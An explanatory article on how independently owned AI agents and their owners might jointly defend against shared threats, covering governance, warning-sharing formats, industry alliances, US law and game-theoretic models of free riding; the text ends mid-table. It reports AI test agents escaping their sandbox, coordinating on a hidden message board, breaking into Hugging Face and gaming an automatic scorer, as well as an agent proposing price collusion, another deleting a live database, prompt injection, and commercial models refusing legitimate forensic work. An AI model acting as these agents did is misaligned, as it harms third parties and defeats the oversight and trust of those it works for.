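# Coordination among independently owned AI agents and collective defence against threats

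## What is collective defence among agents with different owners?

Collective defence is an arrangement in which several parties jointly prepare for or respond to a threat to any one of them. States do this through alliances, and companies do it more loosely when their security teams warn one another about new malicious software. AI agents, a new kind of participant, are AI systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps with limited human direction. Organisations now use them to write code, process insurance claims and answer customers. These organisations rely on much of the same software and face the same attackers, so what one organisation's agent finds could help protect another.

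*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as working in a loop. The agent plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. A large language model does the planning. Ordinary software turns the model's text into actions, such as running a command, and feeds the results back to the model.

The developer that trained an agent's model is usually a different organisation from the owner, which deploys the agent, sets its objective and is responsible for what it does. Researchers often call the owner the "principal". To communicate, agents need a protocol, a set of agreed rules for exchanging messages and calling each other or their tools. A shared threat is an attacker, flaw or misbehaving AI system that can harm several owners.

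Suppose a bank, a hospital and a code host (a company that stores software and distributes it to programmers) each run AI agents, and the models come from three different developers. An attacker slips malicious code into an update of a software package that all three use. The bank's agent spots it first, when it tests the update and records the package sending passwords to an unfamiliar server. The bank can protect itself within a minute by refusing the update, but the hospital is due to install it tonight and the code host is still distributing it.

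### What changes when nobody controls all the agents

If one company ran all of these agents, most of the remaining work would be routine. It could order every agent to drop the package, read the logs to see which machines already had it, and retrain or replace an agent that responded badly. With three owners, nobody can command, inspect or retrain all of the agents.

Much research on automated defence deals with the easier case, in which all the defenders are designed to be on the same side. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes one example, CAGE Challenge 4, a 2024 competition in which several agents defend one simulated network. Coordination is still hard there, because each agent sees only its own segment of the network and receives alerts that include false alarms and miss some intrusions.

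In a report for the Australian government's industry department, Reid and colleagues classify deployments by how much governance the agents share. Under "singular governance", one organisation governs every agent. Under "federated governance", several organisations join a shared environment with agreed rules. Contracts cover conduct, liability and disputes, while shared infrastructure handles message formats, identity and monitoring. They compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine despite two national regulators because an international body sets the common framework. In an "open environment", there is no central authority, and the only standards are those participants choose to adopt.

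The bank, the hospital and the code host fall between the federated and open cases. The bank and the hospital have both accepted the code host's terms of service, but probably nothing binds them to each other.

As an owner moves away from singular governance, it loses some visibility and control. Each organisation's logs and monitoring stop at its own boundary, so a hospital cannot examine how a bank's agent reached its verdict. Once an agent has sent data or made a commitment across that boundary, its owner needs help from the other side or a court to reverse it. Reid and colleagues also found no arrangement for a joint halt when a failure spreads across platforms. Stock exchanges have automatic trading pauses and software registries can roll back a bad release, but the operators of different agent platforms have no forum for acting together and no clear legal protection for doing so.

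This framework is for thinking about risk and does not measure how often these failures occur. The same work reports, from conversations with a selection of companies in mid-2026, that organisations rarely connect their agents to one another on purpose, even in-house, so its account of open environments is partly a description of what could happen. Still, the basic point doesn't depend on scale. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) argues, securing each agent separately leaves out the threats that arise between agents, such as an attack whose individual steps all look harmless.

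### Three levels of joint defence

At the lowest level, owners exchange information, as when the bank's security staff ring the hospital's. Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre for this purpose. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) considers one for AI, through which developers, large deployers and governments would share incidents, near misses and lessons that each now learns alone. It ranks such sharing second in importance among its priorities and sixth in cost-effectiveness. *AI Integrity* (2026) objects that the centre in the US government's AI Action Plan would serve critical infrastructure sectors that use AI but leave out the companies that develop the most advanced models. The bank in the example would therefore be a member, but the developer of its agent's model would not.

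At the next level, agents exchange warnings automatically, which requires a machine-readable format. Computer security already has STIX, a common language for describing threats and remedies, and TAXII, a protocol for sending STIX records between organisations. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) proposes adding fields for threats specific to AI, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text for an agent to read and follow as an instruction. The bank's agent could then publish the package's name, its version and a digital fingerprint of the file, and the hospital's agent could check its own update queue against them.

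At the highest level, agents act together. The code host's agent withdraws the package, the hospital's agent isolates any machine that has it, and the bank's agent cancels the exposed passwords. *Federated Stream-Processing and Latency-Gated Response for Cross-Sector Threat Detection and Collaborative Containment* (2026) argues for treating this as a separate problem from sharing warnings. Existing platforms mostly circulate lists of known bad addresses and files after an incident and cannot safely trigger a response. The paper's alternative combines signals from several sectors and, according to its designers, cuts off the affected part of a network in under two seconds.

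Each level is faster than the one before, but a mistake does more harm. A mistaken phone call wastes an hour of somebody's time, while a mistaken automatic isolation could take a hospital ward's records offline.

### Coordination, cooperation and collusion

Coordination means adjusting one's actions to fit those of others. It can fail even between parties who want exactly the same thing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this miscoordination and illustrates it with an experiment. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early language model, on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The models are old and the researchers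 built in the clash deliberately, so the numbers are weak evidence about agents today, but the experiment does show how rules that each work on their own can fail in combination.

Cooperation also requires each party to accept a burden, or give up an advantage, for a result that benefits them jointly. If the bank and the hospital both want the package gone but their agents label it differently, they have a coordination problem. A better message format won't help if the bank keeps quiet to avoid embarrassment, because that is a cooperation problem. Hammond and colleagues expect more capable agents to communicate better and so miscoordinate less, but think greater capability may make outcomes worse where interests conflict.

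Collusion is coordination that harms the agents' owners or the public and that they have not sanctioned. If a second bank joined the warning channel, the channel could carry proposals about loan rates as well as alerts about bad software. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the testing company Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that the model Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated business, had proposed common price levels to rival agents without being told to. Closing the channel would not remove the risk. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36% after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms, although the algorithms had no explicit means of communicating. Collective defence therefore needs limits on what agents may coordinate about, as well as ways of helping them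 coordinate.

### Threats from outside and from within

Shared threats come in four broad classes, and a single incident can belong to more than one.

Human attackers can use AI to work faster and attack more targets. They can also divide an attack among several AI agents, as some security-testing systems do. Schroeder de Witt describes systems in which a planning agent divides a simulated break-in among specialised agents, with one doing reconnaissance and another exploiting what the first finds.

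Flaws in common software expose everyone who uses it, whether an attacker planted them, as with the poisoned package, or a programmer made a mistake. The tools that agents call over the internet are another source of shared flaws, and other agents increasingly write these tools. Reid and colleagues cite research from the UK AI Security Institute on servers for one widely used tool protocol, in which the share showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

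Compromised agents are a third class. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page or a message can take over an agent that reads it, and the instructions can include an order to pass them on to other agents. Researchers cited by Reid and colleagues counted 506 attempts to inject instructions in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, though the count doesn't show how many succeeded.

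Finally, an agent may exceed its instructions with no attacker involved. Reid and colleagues mention a coding agent from the company Replit that, according to its user, deleted a live database. In July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI went much further and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

In the last two classes, the threat can be one of the defenders. Collective defence, in the strict sense, means that members help each other against somebody outside the group. Under collective security, everyone joins one agreement and promises to act against any member that becomes an aggressor. The League of Nations and the United Nations were both based on this more ambitious idea. It requires members to agree on who the aggressor is, which is difficult when a compromised agent still has its owner's name and valid credentials.

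Any group that acts on its members' warnings has to plan for a member whose warnings are false. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding a single persuasive adversary to a group of debating language models lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Debating a question differs considerably from defending a network, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals, *Multi-Agent Security*, still lists the effect of a few malicious agents on cooperation as a topic for study.

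### From one detection to three safe owners

In the package example, protecting the hospital and the code host requires five things: detection, a credible warning, a format that the recipients' agents can read, authority to act on the warning, and a reason for everyone to take part. If any one is missing, the defence fails. If each were in place nine times in ten, independently of the others, the defence would work about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The figures are invented, but they show why improving detection alone has limited value.

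Assuming the bank's agent is right, it has detected the threat, but making the warning credible is harder. The bank can attach a digital signature, a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a key can produce and anyone can check. The signature shows who sent the warning, but not whether the package is malicious. An attacker who had taken over the bank's agent could sign a false warning about a legitimate security tool and get the hospital to remove it. Evidence helps more than a signature here, because the hospital can repeat the test if the warning includes the file's fingerprint and a record of what the package did.

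A shared format solves only part of the reading problem. Reid and colleagues point out that two organisations can use the same field and mean different things by it. For example, "compromised" might mean that the package contains malicious code, or only that someone stole its maintainer's password, and the right response differs. Free text could explain which is meant and describe attacks that no existing field covers, but it could also carry a prompt injection. Schroeder de Witt treats this as a basic tension, because agents need free-form communication to handle unfamiliar tasks, but it also opens new routes of attack.

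The hospital's agent may read the warning correctly at two in the morning but have no permission to act on it. Owners restrict permissions for good reason, and Reid and colleagues recommend human review before consequential actions, though this slows the response. One compromise is to decide in advance that the agent can postpone an update by itself but needs a person's approval to remove anything already installed. The code host's authority to act matters more than the hospital's, because withdrawing the package protects every customer who hasn't yet downloaded it, though it doesn't help those who have.

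Both organisations also need a reason to take part. The bank was safe a minute after its agent found the problem. Sending a warning takes staff time, may reveal how close the bank came to installing the package, and invites blame if the alarm is false. Reid and colleagues expect such worries about reputation to continue to keep most agent failures out of public view. For the hospital, checking a stranger's warning takes effort each time, and after enough false alarms its staff will stop looking.

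## How do AI developers and other companies defend together today?

When AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, both companies had to deal with the attack, and neither could give the other orders. Hugging Face could see the attack but didn't know who was behind it, and OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing. Both companies later published detailed accounts that show how the attack was discovered, who warned whom and how long each step took.

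### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running tests based on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to find and exploit software flaws. To measure the models at full strength, it had switched off safeguards that its public products use, and it relied on an isolated environment to contain the agents. The agents escaped and, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model did most of this.

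The attack exposed little customer content. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reprints a summary in which Hugging Face lists five customer datasets that the agents opened, all apparently connected with the tests. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) points out that, beyond customer content, the agents reached an internal database, service credentials and several clusters of servers.

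The agents worked together on a large scale. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI systems, examined transcripts that OpenAI gave them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents, each in a separate test environment, used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) puts the number of messages at 70,000. After one agent found a way to extract files from a Hugging Face server, hundreds of others were using it within hours. Some agents ended their own test runs early so the others could learn how the scoring program reacted.

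In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson looked for signs that any agent had tried to report or stop the others and found none in the evidence then public. He suggests this is partly because an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat.

Hugging Face and the outside investigators, METR and Redwood, disagree about the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test solutions. METR and Redwood had better evidence because they could also read the agents' written reasoning, and they found that the agents already had a way to produce answers. The reason agents gave most often for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept answers they had obtained by cheating. A victim normally has only its own logs, so it needs records from the attacking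 agent's owner to find out what the agent was trying to do and whether it is likely to come back.

The table combines the main dates from the two companies' accounts.

| Date (2026) | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | |
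| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service, and shut it down | |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume | |
| 9 July | | First attacker action that investigators later recover |
| 11 July | | Agents enter production systems |
| 13 July | | Security team cuts off access |
| 16 July | | Company announces the intrusion, with the attacker unknown |
| 17 July | Company contacts Hugging Face, as a customer worried about its own data | |
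| 19 July | A new alert leads staff to the tests | |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and get in touch | Company confirms that it has already replaced two of them |
| 21 July | Company announces that its models were responsible | |
| 27 July | | Company publishes a technical timeline |
| 26 August | Company publishes its report, on the same day as METR and Redwood | |

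Published figures for the length of the attack differ because they cover different periods. The actions that Hugging Face recovered run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, about four and a half days. The agents spent roughly the first two days preparing outside Hugging Face. They were inside its systems for about two and a half days, and Dubach notes that the company corrected its wording on this point.

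The counts of actions need similar care. Hugging Face's first notice mentioned more than 17,000 recorded events, and its later timeline gives about 17,600, grouped into some 6,280 clusters. The daily breakdown in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds up to 17,613. Of these, 4,914 fall on 9 and 10 July, so at least 28% of the actions counted as part of the attack on Hugging Face took place before the agents had entered its systems. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the actions failed. The total is therefore a poor measure of damage, though it gives a better idea of how much material the defenders had to search.

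### What helped the defenders and what delayed them

Hugging Face found the intrusion with the help of AI. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort security alerts, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that linking several alerts exposed the attack. The later timeline, according to noze, shows that several layers of security software had produced signals during the attack, but nothing raised their priority or linked them in time. Both accounts can be true if the alerts were linked late.

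Two things made it harder to connect the alerts. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's engineers, who explained that thousands of failed attempts hid the few that worked. The agents also did 44% of their recorded work on 11 July, a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend made a difference.

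Staff used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from the log of recorded events. They estimate that this took hours instead of the days the usual methods would have taken. The agents' analysis also found more of the stolen passwords and keys, which mattered because a company has to replace every stolen key. A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of them, noze reports, because the attacking agents had disguised their traffic. Once the defenders had worked out the disguise, they recovered four times as many.

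Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which Forlini's July article identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work because it involved giving them real attack commands, and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs within Hugging Face's systems.

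Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. It advises other companies to prepare for an emergency by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. That suits a company with its own powerful computers and staff who know how to use them. A hospital may have neither. For such organisations, developers can instead approve trusted defenders in advance and relax the restrictions for them. On 21 July, eight days after the attack ended, OpenAI (2026) announced in its first statement on the incident that it had admitted Hugging Face to its own such scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Anthropic's Project Glasswing also gives selected organisations a powerful model for defensive work.

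OpenAI's delay had a different cause. It had evidence but didn't recognise what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed signals. The most striking is the alert of 27 June, which staff correctly traced to agents using an internal service as a message board, yet they let the test continue. After a more serious discovery on 5 July, they shut the service down, but the people in charge of incident response still didn't realise that the agents were organising through it. Agents built a new message board on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed.

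OpenAI could not have warned Hugging Face about an attack it had not noticed, but it knew by 5 July that agents in a test had seized control of one of its own systems. The only outside company it told was JFrog, which makes the program OpenAI had been running, and to which it reported the software flaw involved on 6 July. Software companies have long followed a routine called responsible disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and leaves time for a repair. No comparable routine exists for telling other companies that a group of agents has started to break out of its tests, or for deciding which companies to tell.

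Between 16 and 20 July, the two companies held different parts of the evidence. Hugging Face's investigation had found the network name of an OpenAI system and an account on an outside storage service. OpenAI's investigators later found the same account. When the companies spoke on 17 July, OpenAI was asking as a customer whether the intruder had touched its data. The companies might have discovered the connection three days earlier if they had exchanged names and accounts that day, assuming Hugging Face had already extracted those details from its logs.

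Three days would have helped OpenAI, though not Hugging Face, which had cut the agents off by then. On 19 July, agents in another test found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI stopped the tests only after that day's alert.

Early warnings also contained mistakes. According to Dubach, Hugging Face clarified on 30 July that the creators of ExploitGym had not helped run the test, and that Modal, a cloud company whose customer the agents had exploited, had not itself been breached. Companies that act automatically on one another's warnings would need to receive such corrections just as quickly, or some would keep blocking an innocent supplier.

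Nobody outside OpenAI and Hugging Face has published a full account of the defence. METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI to study only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, mostly over seven days. They did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the intrusion reached or how well the company investigated. They took no payment, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings, and Hugging Face used its own forensic specialists, but those experts worked for the companies involved.

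### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The chip maker Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance within days of the incident. Its members develop and share tools for protecting software and AI agents. The alliance argues on its home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, that defenders need systems they can inspect, adapt and run on their own computers. Hugging Face's experience with GLM-5.2 fits that argument well. The argument also suits Nvidia commercially, since organisations that run their own models need chips.

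Membership grew quickly, passing 120 by early August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Members include Microsoft, Adobe, Dell, the French developer Mistral and Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack. In October, Tech.eu reported that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were not on the list. These four include the company whose agents carried out the attack and the one whose models refused to help investigate it.

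Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, told a conference in Prague that hundreds of companies were waiting to be vetted by the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that now runs the alliance. He did not make clear whether OpenAI was among them. The alliance grew out of an earlier letter that urged the White House to support open-source AI. OpenAI and Google both signed that letter, so a general objection to open models is unlikely to explain their absence from the alliance.

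The alliance seems to require very little of its members. On its home page, it invites them to contribute tools, models or research, to work on shared standards and to help shape advice for governments. The software company GitLab joined in October to share work it was already doing and to learn from others, according to its *Building AI security in the open* (2026), which mentions no duty to report an incident or to help another member under attack. Asked whether members would share with rivals, Weatherford conceded that some would always wonder whether it was best for their own company. He cited the number of participants as a sign of commitment, but that is weak evidence when joining requires so little and each member can benefit from what the others contribute.

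The alliance's most relevant proposal for joint defence is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). SAFE would confidentially collect reports of AI incidents and near misses, promptly notify those affected, and recommend controls for recurring failures. *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat* (Kerravala, 2026) describes its introduction at the Black Hat security conference on 4 August, and *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) also covers the proposal.

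SAFE might have helped with the events of July in two ways. The exchange would collect near misses like OpenAI's discoveries of 27 June and 5 July, and a report might have led other companies to watch for agents leaving messages in odd places. Later, staff at the exchange could have compared the clues from both companies and noticed the shared account. Both depend on OpenAI belonging to the exchange and choosing to report. OpenAI's staff would also have had to recognise the events as worth reporting, which they largely failed to do even within the company. A central store of failures, some not yet repaired, would also attract attackers.

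In early September SAFE was still a proposal open for public comment. The alliance's partners have since produced Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for finding and reducing security risks in AI models, which Nvidia released on 1 December. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* lists Microsoft, Cisco and Hugging Face among the contributors, and notes that Nvidia expects to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. These tools let a company test a model before relying on it, but they do not carry warnings between companies during an attack. Competitors can cooperate more easily on tests than on warnings, because publishing a test doesn't require anyone to admit to a failure.

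### The Frontier Model Forum and the sector centres

The leading AI developers Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It supports research on the safety of the most advanced models and helps its members agree on good practice. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause serious harm.

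All four developers missing from the alliance in October are on that list, and Microsoft belongs to both groups. The forum's agreement gives its members a channel for warning one another, so OpenAI could have used it to tell Anthropic or Google what its agents had done in June, but Hugging Face was not a member. A small group of similar companies can more easily agree on confidentiality and trust one another with embarrassing facts, but most of the companies that its members' agents might attack do not belong to the group.

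Organisations in other industries usually share warnings through an information sharing and analysis centre. The US government began encouraging industries to set these up in 1998, and banks and hospitals each have one. A typical centre charges its members a fee, gathers their reports, removes the attacked company's name and sends out the useful details. Reports are labelled to show how widely recipients may share them. Members mostly share by choice, although separate laws may require them to report serious incidents to a regulator.

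In the package example, the hospital's centre could tell every other hospital about the poisoned update, but the bank that found it belongs to a different centre. The centres exchange information, but with some delay. An AI company that supplies both industries may belong to neither centre.

A centre for AI could close that gap if its membership were broad enough. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned the Department of Homeland Security to create one, so that critical industries could share information about AI security threats. One objection is that this centre would leave out AI developers. The attack on Hugging Face strengthens that objection, because the most useful early evidence was in a developer's own logs.

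### Legal limits on sharing

Rival companies that talk to each other often worry first about competition law. The US and the European Union both prohibit agreements between companies that restrict competition, and a regular meeting about security could turn into one about prices or release dates. Sharing technical warnings carries little risk. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said in joint guidance that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. A joint decision to delay a dangerous model, or to refuse service to a particular customer, is harder to defend legally because it limits what the companies sell.

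The main US legal protection for sharing threat information is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. A company that shares threat indicators or defensive measures under the act's rules is immune from lawsuits and exempt from federal antitrust law for doing so. Before sharing, the company must remove personal details it knows are unrelated to the threat. Information it shares with the federal government is exempt from public records requests. The act does not require anyone to share.

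Congress originally set the law to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it for a few months that November, then extended it in early 2026 until 30 September 2026. Information that companies have shared since that date is protected only if Congress has renewed the act again. Short renewals are also a problem, because a company's lawyers will hesitate to approve a permanent automatic feed to competitors when its legal protection may end within months.

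Even at full strength, the act covers some parts of an AI incident better than others. Its definition of a threat indicator includes malicious network addresses and the flaws that an attacker uses, so the clues that connected the two companies in July would probably qualify. A description of how training had made a model so persistent is much harder to fit into the definition, though other developers might learn more from it than from any list of addresses.

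The act also protects a company from liability for sharing information about an incident, but not for the incident itself. After the July attack, Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against breaking into computers. He compared the case to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that escaped onto the early internet and led to its author's conviction. The comparison is imperfect because the law's hacking offences generally require intentional or knowing conduct, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have meant its agents to enter Hugging Face. A civil claim for carelessness might be easier to prove. Either way, a company that describes its failures frankly gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it.

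Confidentiality shaped what both companies released. OpenAI's report refers to one affected service only as "Organization 1". Forlini noted in an August article that the report also omits the instructions researchers gave the agents and the code that Hugging Face had included in its own report. OpenAI's outside experts, including CrowdStrike, assisted its lawyers. Companies often arrange investigations this way to keep the findings out of court, but doing so also gives them a reason not to share the findings with other defenders.

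### The open letter of 27 August

The day after the reports came out, organisations began signing OpenAI's public appeal, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. The signatories predict that attacks using AI will become far more common and sophisticated within months. They argue that defenders have a limited time to use the same technology to help repair weaknesses that have built up over years.

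Every organisation is asked to make security an immediate concern for its leaders, fix its worst weaknesses first and restrict what each user and program can do. Security companies are asked to test their products against the most capable models and help operators of essential services install those products. Governments are asked to pay to defend services that cannot afford their own defence, and to improve existing channels for sharing threat information. Developers of advanced AI are asked to offer defenders model access, money and training, and to make agents traceable to whoever is responsible for them.

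The letter is not binding. Organisations apply to support it and, if approved, are listed by name. It includes no sums of money, deadlines or duty to report progress. It proposes some sensible measures of success, including how many organisations gain protection and how quickly defenders contain attacks, but does not assign anyone to collect the figures.

Critics object that the letter mostly asks for security work that experts have recommended for decades, such as fixing software flaws quickly and restricting permissions. Organisations that still don't do this work usually lack the money or staff. The letter calls the work urgent and urges governments and AI companies to provide both, but without a commitment from any of them, organisations such as hospitals will have no more money for it than before.

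The details of the July attack are the best reply to this criticism. The agents discovered new software flaws, but noze argues that three ordinary mistakes turned a break-in into a serious incident. A configuration error gave a shared account administrator rights, a key for creating identity tokens was stored where a compromised program could read it, and a valid key to the company's private network was left exposed. Hugging Face drew the same conclusion in its timeline: "Machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders." A human intruder might have overlooked the badly configured account for years, but agents that try thousands of routes in a weekend are much more likely to find it. On this evidence, familiar security work has become more valuable, and "more of the same" may be roughly what a company in Hugging Face's position should do.

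The letter is weaker on the developers' side of the problem. It describes attackers as outsiders on whom governments should "impose costs", and it includes no call for AI companies to contain the agents they are testing or to warn a company that those agents may have harmed. Traceable agents would have helped Hugging Face identify the source sooner, though agents that were hiding their activity might have hidden their identity too. Dubach recommends two more direct measures. A developer should stop a test as soon as an agent crosses a boundary set for it, even if the behaviour is scientifically interesting, and should have a tested way to contact any outside company affected. OpenAI could have taken the first measure on 27 June, when its staff traced the alert to the test but let the test continue.

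## Does each owner have reason to contribute?

The effort requested in OpenAI's letter and by Nvidia's alliance is voluntary, so each organisation decides how much to do. It often serves its own interest by doing less than the group needs. Much of the safety that owners create for one another is a public good, meaning that people can enjoy it whether or not they contributed, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. When the code host withdraws the poisoned package, even customers who have never reported a problem benefit. Those customers can free ride, as small members of a military alliance sometimes do, relying on others' defensive work while contributing little or nothing.

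### Three ways in which contributions combine

The temptation to free ride depends on how individual contributions combine to produce the result. Economists traditionally treated the result as their sum. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other possibilities. Under a weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone. Under a best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts.

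Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the rules with a city under attack. If one wall defends the city and its strength depends on all the builders' work, it is a total-effort defence. If the attackers can climb over the wall at its lowest point, it is a weakest-link defence. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, it is a best-shot defence.

Pooling warnings is close to a total-effort task, because each owner sees part of an attack and each report adds information. Patching and guarding credentials are closer to weakest-link tasks when systems trust one another, since one stolen key may give an attacker access to all of them. Finding a flaw in common software is a best-shot task, because one thorough search is enough if the finder tells everyone else. Many incidents combine these tasks. For example, one owner can find a poisoned package, but every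 owner that installed it has to remove it.

### What the bank, the code host and the hospital would do

In Varian's model, owner i receives a net benefit of

vᵢP(F) − cxᵢ

where vᵢ is the value it places on the system staying safe, xᵢ is its effort and c is the cost of a unit of effort. P is the probability that the system stays safe. It depends on F, which is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the owners' efforts.

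Suppose that P = 1 − e^(−F), so each unit of effort removes about 63% of the remaining risk, and that each unit costs 10. The bank values safety at 100, the code host at 50 and the hospital at 20. The hospital's figure is low because it has little money to spend, and the model excludes harm to its patients.

With total effort, the bank keeps adding effort until another unit would bring it less than the unit costs, which happens when 100e^(−F) = 10. That gives F = ln 10 ≈ 2.30 and a 90% chance of staying safe. Alone, the code host would have stopped at 1.61 units and the hospital at 0.69. The bank's effort already exceeds both amounts, so they contribute nothing. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no owner can gain by changing its own choice alone. The best result for the group counts the value of safety to all three owners, so effort continues until 170e^(−F) = 10, which gives a 94%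 chance of staying safe. The group loses little by falling short of this, since the owners' combined net benefit is 130 instead of about 132, but the bank bears the entire cost and may resent it.

The weakest-link rule causes more trouble. No owner gains by contributing more than the hospital, so in the best equilibrium all three stop at the hospital's 0.69 units and the system is safe only 50% of the time. Any lower level that all three share, including zero, is also an equilibrium, because an owner who contributes more alone achieves nothing. A unit from every owner costs 30 in total, so the combined net benefit is highest where 170e^(−x) = 30, when the system is safe about 82% of the time. The net benefit would then be 88, compared with 64 in the best equilibrium.

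Best-shot defence has two equilibria. In one, the bank does all the work and reliability is 90%. In the other, the code host does it and reliability is 80%. The bank prefers the second, because it gets a benefit of 80 without doing any work, compared with 67 after costs if it does the work itself. Varian mentions only the equilibrium in which the most motivated owner acts, but the one in which the code host acts is just as stable. There is no equilibrium in which the hospital does all the work, because it would stop at 50% and the bank would step in.

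| Rule | Who contributes | Reliability | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Bank only | 90% | 94% |
| Weakest link (best equilibrium) | All three, at the hospital's level | 50% | 82% |
| Best shot | Bank only, or code host only | 90% or 80% | 94% |

The order in which owners choose also matters. If the bank could commit to doing nothing before the others chose, the code host would have to take over, even under total effort. Varian advises having the least motivated owner choose first.

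When several owners could do the work, each may also leave it to the others. Cheng (2005) argues in *Redundancy and Reliability* that free riding can make a system less reliable as backups are added. Suppose that checking an update costs any owner 10, and that each owner loses 100 if nobody checks. If they choose independently, and each expects to do equally well by checking or skipping, the chance that nobody checks is 1% with two owners and nearly 8% with ten. Similar reasoning may help explain why widely used software can go without careful review.

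Hirshleifer expected less free riding in weakest-link tasks than in total-effort tasks, and more in best-shot tasks. The experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly supported this. The example above turns out differently because its owners have unequal stakes. Varian shows that if all the owners are identical, the best weakest-link equilibrium is also the optimum, however many owners there are. People do their share when they know that the group fails without them. This is less reassuring when the owners of AI agents include both a large bank and a small clinic, because their stakes differ.

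An owner can also protect itself without helping anyone else. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) separate joint protection from what they call self-insurance, such as keeping backups, in *Security and Insurance Management in Networks with Heterogeneous Agents*. Backups reduce the owner's loss after a breach but leave the breach just as likely. If backups reduced the hospital's stake in joint safety from 20 to 12, the best weakest-link result would fall from 50% to 17%. The hospital would be right to keep them, but the bank and the code host would be less safe.

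### When one owner's breach spreads to another

The owners in Varian's model share a single system that either fails or doesn't. Owners of AI agents more often have separate systems that can infect each other. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) analyses this problem using the example of airline baggage. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't screen its own. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 was in a bag that had been checked in at Malta and transferred twice.

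We can apply their game to the bank and the hospital. An owner without protection has a 20% chance of a direct breach (p = 0.2) and gives the other owner a 25% chance of infection (q = 0.25). A breached owner loses 100 in total, however many breaches it suffers. Protection costs 17 and prevents a direct breach but not infection from the other owner. The expected costs are as follows.

| | Hospital protects | Hospital does not |
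|---|---|---|
| **Bank protects** | 17 each | Bank 42, hospital 20 |
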